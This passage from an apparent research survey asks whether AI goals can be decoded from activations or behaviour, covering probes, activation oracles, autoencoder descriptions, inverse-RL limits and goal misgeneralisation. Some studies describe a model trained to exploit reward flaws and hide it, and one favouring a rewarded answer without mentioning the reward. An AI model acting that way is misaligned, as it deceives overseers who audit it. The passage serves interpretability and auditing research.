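Gemma's state at the line break influences how the model ends a line it has not yet begun, so it seems to be a small goal in the sense of something that controls behaviour. Ma and Rui did not test whether this state combines with other goals, such as a request to mention the sea in the same line.

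### Subgoals that nobody states

In the grid and couplet experiments, the goal was in the prompt or followed closely from it. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models to predict the actions of expert agents. These agents visited coloured places in a certain order while avoiding walls and other colours. Some moved through a grid, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The training data included what each agent saw and did, but not its goal, which was the place it was heading for.

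In the grid version, linear probes could read the current subgoal from the activations. Their accuracy rose until about layer 4 of 6 and stayed high after that. As an agent moved and its destination became clearer, the probe's probability concentrated on the right subgoal. The probe could not have copied the answer from the input, so this is better evidence than a decoded map of a grid in the prompt. However, the decoded subgoal was at first a belief about someone else's goal, because the network's task was to predict another agent.

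Kobayashi and colleagues then turned the network into an agent and tried to control it. For each subgoal g, they trained a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer:

e ← e + U⁽ᵍ⁾e

The network's own weights stayed fixed. Switching on these controllers in the right order made the network complete longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had not occurred in training, with a high success rate. Control worked best in the middle layers, although the subgoal remained readable up to the last layer. This may be because the later layers have already begun to turn the subgoal into particular movements.

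These results come closest to meeting Abel and Ho's requirements. The interventions controlled behaviour over many steps, and a controller had to work with different arrangements of walls and places, so it could not replay a fixed route. But the controllers were trained to produce the right behaviour and may have supplied some of the skill. The experimenters also chose when to switch from one subgoal to the next. Pursuing goals one after another is easier than pursuing two at once, as the rat must to collect both small pieces of cheese. The systems were also small networks trained on navigation, not language models.

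### Language models as decoders

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. To ask about goals more freely, researchers have begun to use language models as decoders. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. The method works as follows:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its activations at one layer.
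2. Write a question for the copy, with a placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. Early in the copy's processing, add each recorded activation to the copy's own activations at its placeholder, scaled to the same length.
4. Let the copy answer in words.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the copy had to answer questions about the instructions the original model had received. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text or predict the words before or after the recorded stretch. Karvonen and colleagues call the resulting decoder an activation oracle.

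One test of hidden aims used models trained to lead a user towards guessing a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle had been trained on activations from the original model, not from these versions, and the word was not in the prompt. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

Such a decoder comes from an enormous family of possible decoders. It has billions of weights and was trained on a great deal of information about the world, so it can produce a plausible answer from very little input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested two earlier methods of this kind on questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained decoder using activations from Llama 3.1 answered 64% correctly on average, as did an ordinary copy of Llama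 given the text instead of the activations. The researchers then trained another network to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as the trained decoder on most types of question.

Li and colleagues separated the two models' knowledge by inventing people, with facts such as their favourite foods and home countries, and teaching these facts only to the model under study. When a person's country fitted their name, the trained decoder named the country correctly 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when they made up both the names and the facts. When the decoder read activations from a model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones that model had learned.

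They also did the reverse and taught the made-up facts only to the decoder. The decoder then named a person's favourite food correctly 45% of the time, although the model it was supposedly describing had never learned the answer. An auditor who asked this kind of decoder about an agent's goal might similarly get the decoder's own expectation of what such an agent would want.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% on three open models, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Since the oracles had no other access to the shuffled facts, they must have read some of them from the activations. But most of their answers were wrong, and because they had not learned to express doubt, they often answered even when their confidence was low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes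 oracles that may also fail to put particular concepts into words even when the activations contain them.

### Descriptions that rebuild the activations

Asking a question about an activation can suggest the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using two language models. One describes an activation in a few short passages of text, and the other reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction closely matches the original. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the original activations.

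They used the method to audit a model that developers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in its own reward system and to hide that it did so. AI auditors with access to the descriptions could find the cause of this behavior without seeing the training data. This is an impressive audit result but weaker evidence about the activations, because the describing model began as a copy of the audited one and had already learned from the same documents about those flaws. As in the experiments with invented people, some of what it wrote could have come from its own weights rather than from the activations it was given.

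The descriptions also contain many false details about the text the model was reading, although their general themes are more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that the usual training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. Chen's alternative rewards a description for identifying the whole range of activations that fit it, which slowed the growth of unsupported details and kept the gains in usefulness.

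*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a text can identify an activation correctly while describing it wrongly. Suppose the first model always wrote "avoid" when an agent was seeking something, and "seek" when it was avoiding it. The second model could learn this convention and rebuild every activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate, but a consistent swap of meanings would survive translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the usual score with that of a separately trained rebuilding model, which should do worse if the original pair relies on a private convention.

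An intervention can detect the swap more directly. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations at a single position. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random direction did. If the pair of models had swapped the two words, the edit should have made odd answers less common. The edit also did more than promote a word from the description, since it didn't mention odd numbers. It changed which numbers the model represented as rewarded, and the model's answers changed accordingly. But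 the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

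## Can a goal be read from behaviour alone?

Outside observers of a commercial AI system, or of a person, usually have no activations to decode, but they can study the policy, or rule for choosing actions. A decoder for goals then takes a policy and returns a goal. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that builds such decoders, usually assume that the agent acts optimally, or optimally apart from random mistakes. They need some such assumption because a policy depends on both what the agent wants and how well it pursues that goal.

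### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a policy into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each state, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. If we ignore the obstacles, at least four pairs fit the two-exit agent, which walks to whichever exit a coin picks:

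| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximiser: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for the coin's exit, 0 for the other |
| Minimiser: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for the coin's exit, 0 for the other |
| Follower: ignores the reward and obeys the coin | 0 for everything |
| Mixed: maximises if the coin picks north, minimises if it picks south | 1 for the north exit, 0 for the south exit |

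An agent that walks to an exit could be maximising a reward for reaching it or minimising a reward for avoiding it. Watching the agent in other buildings would not show which, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour the same everywhere.

The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and prove that this doesn't help. The minimiser and its reward are only two minus signs longer than the maximiser and its reward. More generally:

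1. Given any compatible pair, a short program recovers the policy by running the planner on the reward.
2. Given the policy, a short program builds a follower that outputs it, or a maximiser with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, or the matching minimiser.
3. These artificial pairs therefore cannot be much longer than the simplest compatible pair.

The true pair can at best roughly tie with them. The proof assumes a programming language in which the operations in the first two steps are short, because a language designed to favour the true pair could give it a one-letter name.

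The artificial maximiser happens to look right for the two-exit agent, but it goes wrong once the agent makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's steering jams on wet days, so that the agent always ends up at the north exit on those days. The recipe then assigns a reward of 1 to the north exit on wet days, which treats the fault as a goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of human goals is much longer than the artificial ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to specify how much of each price was bias. People from different cultures judge this differently, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions, so the policy alone doesn't supply the answer. The conjecture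 seems plausible, but the problem with the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

Whether a goal can be read from behaviour alone matters a great deal for an assistant that acts for someone after only watching them. Whatever the assistant does, its shortfall in reward will be at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

People read one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, which they cannot have learned from observation alone. Choosing a planner amounts to choosing a decoder. If we assume that the two-exit agent is a maximiser and that its map is not reversed, its reward must be higher for the coin's exit than for the other.

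### Agents and devices

One could first ask whether a system is worth describing in terms of goals at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They compare agents, which pursue a goal with some unknown error rate, with devices, which follow direct rules from inputs to actions. If both are equally likely at the start, then

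P(agent | y) = M_g(y) / (M_g(y) + M_d(y))

where y is the observed sequence of actions. M_g is the probability of those actions averaged over the candidate goals, and M_d is the same average over the candidate devices.

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with four balloons, each a possible goal. The devices could react only to their last move and the square ahead. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each average, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

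| Movement | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |

The circling triangle is almost certainly a device, while the one that took a roundabout route is almost certainly an agent. The last two rows describe the same path, and its classification depends on whether the observer considers the possibility that an agent might change its mind.

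We can apply the formula to the two-exit agent. Suppose the coin picks each exit five times in ten episodes and the agent always obeys. If the only candidate goal is "the coin's exit" and all error rates are equally likely, M_g is 1/11. A device has a separate error rate for each result of the coin, so M_d is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. The probability that the system is an agent rather than a device is then 77%.

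If we add three goals (always north, always south, and the exit the coin did not pick) and weight all the goals equally, the probability falls to 62%. It would fall further if the last goal did not fit as well as the original one. The two fit equally well because the formula allows error rates up to 100%, and an agent that always errs is a minimiser. So when there are only two actions, this version of the formula can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

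The more goals an observer considers, the less weight each one gets. If there are 1,000 candidates and only "the coin's exit" fits, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.3%, and raising it back to 50% takes about 4,000 episodes. An observer who considers many goals can still find the right one, but needs more evidence.

The weights on devices also have to be sensible. Orseau and colleagues warn that if the weights penalise devices for computing time but don't penalise agents for planning, everything may look like an agent. They suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate.

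### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out the devices and compare a goal with chance. For a given utility function U, which scores outcomes, they consider agents of every level of competence that are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these agents choose action a in situation s with probability

π_β(a|s) ∝ exp(β E[U|a,s])

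The number β is the agent's competence. At zero it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the observed policy π than random choice does:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log₂ π_β(a|s) − log₂(1/|A|)]

where |A| is the number of actions. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best fit is β = ln 2 and the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 1 bit.

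The two-exit agent also scores 1 bit if the utility function rewards reaching the coin's exit. It scores zero if the utility function can depend only on which exit it reaches, because it uses each exit half the time and so seems to have no preference. MacDermott and colleagues point out that for agents that follow instructions, the variables the goal may concern must include the instruction, which is the role the coin plays here.

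The agent also scores 1 bit for the opposite goal, with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They note that one could give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance. That would pick out the natural goal, but only with a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

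When the goal is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over all the candidates, so adding candidates can never lower it. The extreme case is a goal that concerns the agent's own actions. Suppose an agent leaves by the north or south exit in each of ten episodes, following an arbitrary fixed list. One of the 1,024 possible lists matches its behaviour, and a utility function that rewards exactly that list gives the agent the full 10 bits. An agent following any other fixed list would also get 10 bits. If we instead average over the 1,024 goals with equal weights, as Orseau and colleagues do with the goals they consider, the matching goal's weight of 1/1,024 cancels its 10 bits, and the advantage over chance disappears. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the agent's actions out of the variables a goal can concern, and mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

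A large family of candidate goals can also change which goal fits best. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small windy grid with a cliff, widening the target from one square to several. As the target grew, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching a big target is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when a neural network could represent any of a wide range of goals, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone. This best-fitting goal was narrower than the one the agent had been optimised for.

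They also prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, if each exit led to its own street, MEG could never be higher for the street than for the exit.

The score also covers only the situations the agent encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they then spend their time in different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions, or an understanding of the algorithm inside a network, might distinguish real goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

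### Machines that solve a decision problem

Other researchers ask whether an attribution of goals and beliefs is consistent, whether or not it predicts well. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent gets incomplete evidence about a hidden state of the world and earns rewards that depend on that state and on its actions. The observer chooses a POMDP and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each internal state m a probability distribution over the hidden states. The interpretation is consistent if:

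- after every input that the attributed beliefs allow, the new internal state maps to the belief that Bayes' rule requires; and
- the machine's output is always the best action given that belief, so ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)), where ω gives the output and π* is the optimal rule.

The hidden states and rewards may exist only in the observer's mathematics, and the machine never receives the rewards. A machine can also pass the test while believing something false, because the test never refers to its real surroundings.

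One observer might read the two-exit agent's memory of "north" as certainty that a prize is at the north exit, while another might read it as certainty that there is a fire at the south exit. The first reading can be consistent with a reward for reaching the prize, and the second with a reward for avoiding the fire. In design B, ψ would have to compute the exclusive-or of the two memory bits. The definition permits this because it doesn't limit how complicated ψ may be.

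Biehl and Virgo use an example from a 1978 paper by E. J. Sondik to show that their definition covers real cases. The machine in the example stores a single number, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. It takes action 1 when the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Their appendix lists the payoffs as rewards, but with those rewards the machine would earn more in the long run by always taking action 1. The payoffs seem to be costs, which would fit the title of Sondik's paper. The belief updates are correct either way, so checking them would not reveal whether the payoffs are rewards or costs.

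*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) attributes goals and beliefs to an agent from its behaviour alone. It attributes them together as a "teleo-environment", an imagined environment that also emits a success signal the agent cannot see. An observer may attribute a teleo-environment to an agent if the agent's policy maximises the probability of at least one success in that environment.

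Every policy has some interpretation of this kind, because all policies are equally good when success is impossible. Requiring a policy to be the only optimal one for some teleo-environment does not single out real agents either. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that the policies that pass this stricter test are exactly the deterministic ones. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible. A policy that sometimes chooses at random is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, so is each of them, and the mixture therefore cannot be the only optimal policy.

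The environment in this proof resembles Putnam's decoder for the rock, because it is built from a complete record of what the system does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever be useful, but their framework cannot rank it below a better one. They see the result as a challenge to methods like the one Orseau and colleagues use. It does show that optimality alone cannot identify agents. A method that gives contrived goals little weight could still identify them, but someone would have to choose the weights.

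Even optimal behaviour does not show which beliefs an agent has. Suppose an agent needs only one success and has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeded, only action A would bring a second success. If it failed, only action B will bring success. The agent can't tell which has happened, so it should choose B. An observer could say that the agent believes it has failed, though this is only 10% likely. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating "value-laden filtering", because it combines the evidence with the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded. The observer could instead interpret the agent as acting in an environment where success can occur only once, and its beliefs would then follow Bayes' rule in the usual way.

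Limits on an agent can change which policies are best. Suppose a driver must turn off at the second junction but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning fails, and so does never turning. Turning with probability ½ at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time. No other policy without memory does as well, so the best policy for such an agent can be a random one. McGregor and colleagues use a problem of this type to show that value-laden filtering can fail for limited agents.

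### Every successful regulator has a model

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it, though their theorem covered only regulators that are not needlessly complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version for all deterministic regulators that act in discrete steps. The observer names a "good set" G of acceptable combinations of agent state x and environment state y. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the combined system never leaves once it is in it. The observer then attributes to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states

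ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

A thermostat controls the heater in a room whose temperature rises by one degree per step when the heater is on and falls by one when it is off. It switches the heater off at 21 degrees or above, switches it on at 19 or below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the good set is 19 to 21 degrees, R contains four combinations: on at 19 or 20, and off at 20 or 21. We can therefore say that the thermostat believes "19 or 20" when the heater is on and "20 or 21" when it is off.

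These beliefs update properly. If the regulator is on and believes "19 or 20", it expects 20 or 21 after the next step. If the reading is then 21, it switches off and believes "20 or 21", which includes the true temperature. The new belief is less precise than the evidence allows, but the definition lets an agent forget. Beliefs update properly for any regulator because the combined system never leaves R, so the new belief must include every environment state that the old belief and the new reading leave possible.

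The model that the theorem guarantees may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated its surroundings are. The model for a detective who rules out suspects one by one would change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a measure of how trivial a model is.

The attributed belief also depends on choices the theorem leaves open. If the good set is 15 to 25 degrees, we can keep the same R, or choose a larger one in which the thermostat, when on, believes only that the room is between 15 and 24 degrees. But if the good set is 19 to 20 degrees, no suitable R exists, so an observer can't consistently say that the thermostat succeeds in keeping the room within that range.

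| Work | What the mathematics establishes | What the observer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Any reward fits any policy, and simplicity does not separate a reward from its opposite | Which planners are rational enough to consider |
| Orseau and colleagues | The odds of agent against device, given the lists | The goals, the devices and their weights |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How far a goal beats chance at predicting actions | The variables that a goal may concern |
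| Biehl and Virgo | A consistent machine updates by Bayes' rule and acts optimally on its beliefs | The hidden states, the rewards and the map ψ |
| McGregor and colleagues | The uniquely optimal policies are the deterministic ones | The environment and what counts as success |
| Virgo and colleagues | Successful regulation always allows consistent belief updates | The agent's boundary, the good set and R |

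### Utilities and goal distributions

All these methods also assume that a goal is a particular kind of mathematical object, and Levine compares two kinds. One, used in economics, is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each complete course of events. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms acts this way, with a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and scale. But their theorem starts from preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer preferences from behaviour without assumptions about the planner.

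In a tradition from theoretical neuroscience called active inference, a goal is a probability distribution g over observations, which is high for what the agent would like to observe. An agent that gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. It chooses the policy π with the lowest value of

F(π) = Σ E[−log₂ g(x_t)] − Σ I(z_t; x_t)

where x_t is the observation at step t and z_t is the hidden state of the world. The first sum is the expected surprise, measured against the goal. The second is the information that the agent expects its observations to give it about the world.

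Without the second sum, the two accounts agree if u = Σ log₂ g(x_t). Any bounded utility function of single observations corresponds to some g in this way, up to a constant. But a utility function can also depend on hidden states. In the earlier example of the guarded vault, it can assign a higher value to the real diamond than to a perfect fake, while g must assign both the same value because they produce the same camera images.

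The information term can change which goal an observer infers. Suppose that an agent would see the result of a fair coin toss at the south exit, gaining 1 bit of information, and would learn nothing at the north exit. Let g be 0.4 for the north exit, 0.3 for the south exit with heads, and 0.3 for the south exit with tails. Going north carries 1.32 bits of surprise. Going south carries 1.74 bits, but subtracting the 1 bit of information leaves 0.74, so the agent goes south. If we triple the corresponding utilities, g becomes about 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23, and the agent goes north. A utility maximiser with the same preferences goes north in both cases, because changing the scale of a utility function never changes the maximiser's choices. So an observer who sees the agent go south will infer that it prefers the south exit if they assume it maximises utility. If they assume active inference, they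 could instead infer that it prefers the north exit but that the information outweighed this preference.

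## How does the choice of decoder change claims about mesa-objectives?

Behaviour alone cannot establish that a system has a mesa-objective, because Hubinger and colleagues define the term to require an internal search for outputs or plans that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. They contrast this with a behavioural objective, which is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the system's actions. Even a bottle cap, which searches for nothing, has a behavioural objective, such as one that gives a score of 1 for doing exactly what the bottle cap does and 0 for anything else.

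The definition doesn't specify a decoder, so it doesn't settle which objectives count as "explicitly represented". A decoder allowed to do any computation on a network's weights could simulate the network in every situation and work out its behavioural objective, so every behavioural objective would count as explicitly represented. If a decoder could read only one neuron at a time, an objective spread over two neurons would not count. Design B of the two-exit agent explicitly represents its destination for a decoder that can compare the agent's two memory bits, but not for a linear decoder.

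The most natural decoder is probably the system's own search process. Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as the one the system is actively using, so an objective should count as explicit if the part of the network that compares plans can read it. This applies the architectural bottleneck principle to goals. However, researchers have to find the search process before they can apply the test.

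### Objectives that never vary

The two-exit agent's destination changes between episodes, so a decoder can gain up to one bit of information about it. But the agent's mesa-objective, if it has one, is more like "reach the exit the coin picked", which is the same in every episode. A probe could always output "the coin's exit" and be right without reading the agent's memory. Every family of decoders therefore gains zero bits about this objective from the memory, whether or not the agent has it, so the result is not evidence that the objective is missing.

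To measure information about an objective, researchers need cases in which the objective varies. They could vary the prompt, for example by telling an agent to seek a marked exit in some runs and avoid it in others. They could use episodes in which the agent's destination changes, for example because of the coin. Or they could train many networks to have different objectives and look for a decoder that works on all of them. If 14 objectives are equally common among the networks, a network's objective carries log₂ 14, or about 3.8, bits of information.

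Varying the prompt or the episode can reveal a network's current goal, but a standing objective that never changes within a network can be detected only by comparing networks. The result then depends on which networks are compared. For example, a decoder that distinguishes networks trained to seek the north exit from networks trained to seek the south exit might fail on a network that came to prefer the north exit by accident.

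Even when an objective stays fixed, it gives different plans different scores, so researchers can look for those scores inside a single network. If a probe finds a number that rises as a route gets shorter, the network may be scoring routes by length. Researchers would still have to intervene on that number to show that the network uses it to choose between routes.

### Objectives that always coincide

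CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents learned to reach the end of the level reliably, but when the researchers placed the coin randomly, they generally ignored it and ran to the end. They could still get past the obstacles but no longer pursued the reward, a kind of failure that Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation.

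No decoder trained on the original levels could have predicted this. *CoinRun* (2023) points out that "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" give the same reward on every such level, so the same policy is best for both. A probe trained on the distance to the coin would also be the same as one trained on the distance to the end, because the labels are identical. Using a different family of decoders or more levels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two goals.

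Only cases where the two objectives call for different behavior can help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. But changing the training levels produces a different agent, so someone who wants to know an existing agent's goal should run it, without retraining, on levels with the coin elsewhere and train any probes on those levels.

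A probe of a CoinRun agent might find both the coin and the end of the level, because an agent can represent a coin that it doesn't want. The result also depends on which part of the agent the decoder reads. The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chose moves, and a "critic", which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies for the coin. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location. A decoder attached to the critic would therefore have recovered a goal that did not control the agent's moves.

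Other games left the agent's objective ambiguous in different ways. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Another agent got rewards for opening chests with keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Collecting keys and opening chests had never coincided exactly as objectives, but keys were scarce enough in training that the agent could pursue them for their own sake without losing reward.

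These experiments do not show that the agents had mesa-objectives. Langosco and colleagues used Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices, which tests behaviour but does not test whether the agents search. "Move right" could easily be a habit. According to *CoinRun*, a trained agent did only 3.63% better than a baseline that moved right at random, and that improvement could plausibly have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

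The definition of a mesa-objective may need to include the set of test situations. In a forum discussion, *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, one participant first proposed that the mesa-objective is whatever objective fits an agent's behaviour in every possible environment. The participant later withdrew this because an optimiser can act against its own objective in some conditions, as people who want to be happy often do. On the revised view, a mesa-objective is defined only relative to a set of situations in which the system pursues it coherently. Another participant doubted that real systems would have mesa-objectives as people usually understand the term, and preferred to ask what a system is trying to do.

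### What each finding supports

Even when researchers have found cases in which the objective varies and can be distinguished from its rivals, narrow families of decoders risk false negatives and broad ones risk false positives. Findings from narrow and broad families therefore support different claims.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow decoder succeeds | The network stores the objective, or something that varies with it, in a simple form | Whether the network uses it |
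| A narrow decoder fails | The objective is not there in that form | Whether it is there in another form |
| A broad decoder succeeds | The activations contain enough information to work out the objective | Whether the network or the decoder worked it out |
| A broad decoder fails | The objective may be absent | Whether training simply failed to find a good decoder |
| Editing the decoded state redirects behaviour | The network uses the state | Whether the state is an objective, a plan or just the next move |
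| Behaviour follows one objective when rivals come apart | That is the better description of the behaviour | Whether the network represents any objective |

Interventions carry a similar risk when a method learns which part of a network's state to copy from one run to another. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that copying the learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. The paper proves that, to first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposing effect, which the method's selection leaves out. Training the method to match the network's output instead of maximising the effect removed most of the excess. An edit is therefore not better evidence of an objective just because it redirects an agent unusually strongly.

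### A network that plans in Sokoban

DRC(3,3), a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, is the best candidate for a mesa-optimiser that researchers have examined in detail. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning algorithm. It has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the squares of the game.

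Earlier researchers had trained linear probes that predicted the network's future moves well from its activations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, instead inspected every channel by hand. They found 59 "path channels", which store moves the network has planned. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the network will push it right. The plan is visible in single channels, so reading it doesn't require a trained decoder.

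To test this, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. They also edited channels to try to make the network take a different move:

| What they edited | Share of edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
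| Directions found by probes for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions found by probes for agent movement | 20.7% |
| Channels that hold the next move | 98.9% to 99.7% |

The family of linear probes was broad enough to include one that put all its weight on the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with future moves. Those channels help a probe predict, which is what it is trained to do, but editing them does little. The box-movement scores are better evidence of a plan than the near-perfect scores in the last row, because changing a record of the next move just before the network acts on it will naturally change the move.

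Because the plan is stored in single channels, the researchers could also trace how the network builds it. The network marks short path segments next to the boxes and the targets, then extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first but soon only one remained. When the researchers cut the connections between the relevant channels, both stayed active. They also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let the network solve a puzzle on a 40 by 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 grids. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks.

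Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimiser with a learned value function, an internal estimate of how good each move is. The evidence for search is strong, since the network represents competing routes, prunes bad ones and selects one. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. Its training reward encouraged getting boxes onto targets, and doing so quickly, because each step carried a 0.1-point penalty.

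The network prefers short routes, but the path channels do not give them higher numbers. Paths grow only a few squares at a time, so a shorter one usually connects a box to a target first, and the network has already chosen it by the time the longer one arrives. The researchers confirmed this explanation by making the network take the longer of two routes. The preference therefore exists only in the timing, and no simple decoder of the path channels would find a score that favours the shorter route while the two compete. A decoder that simulated the network from its weights would find the preference, but it would also find every other regularity in the network's behaviour. So the preference for short routes belongs to the behavioural objective and not to the mesa-objective, unless we allow decoders so broad that the two objectives are the same.

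A decoder could also lead an auditor to make the opposite mistake here. The network also estimates its future reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably does this by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, a linear probe could add up those squares to get the length of the planned route, and an auditor might conclude that the network weighs length when it chooses a route. But the network would have chosen the path that connected first, and computed the length to estimate its reward.

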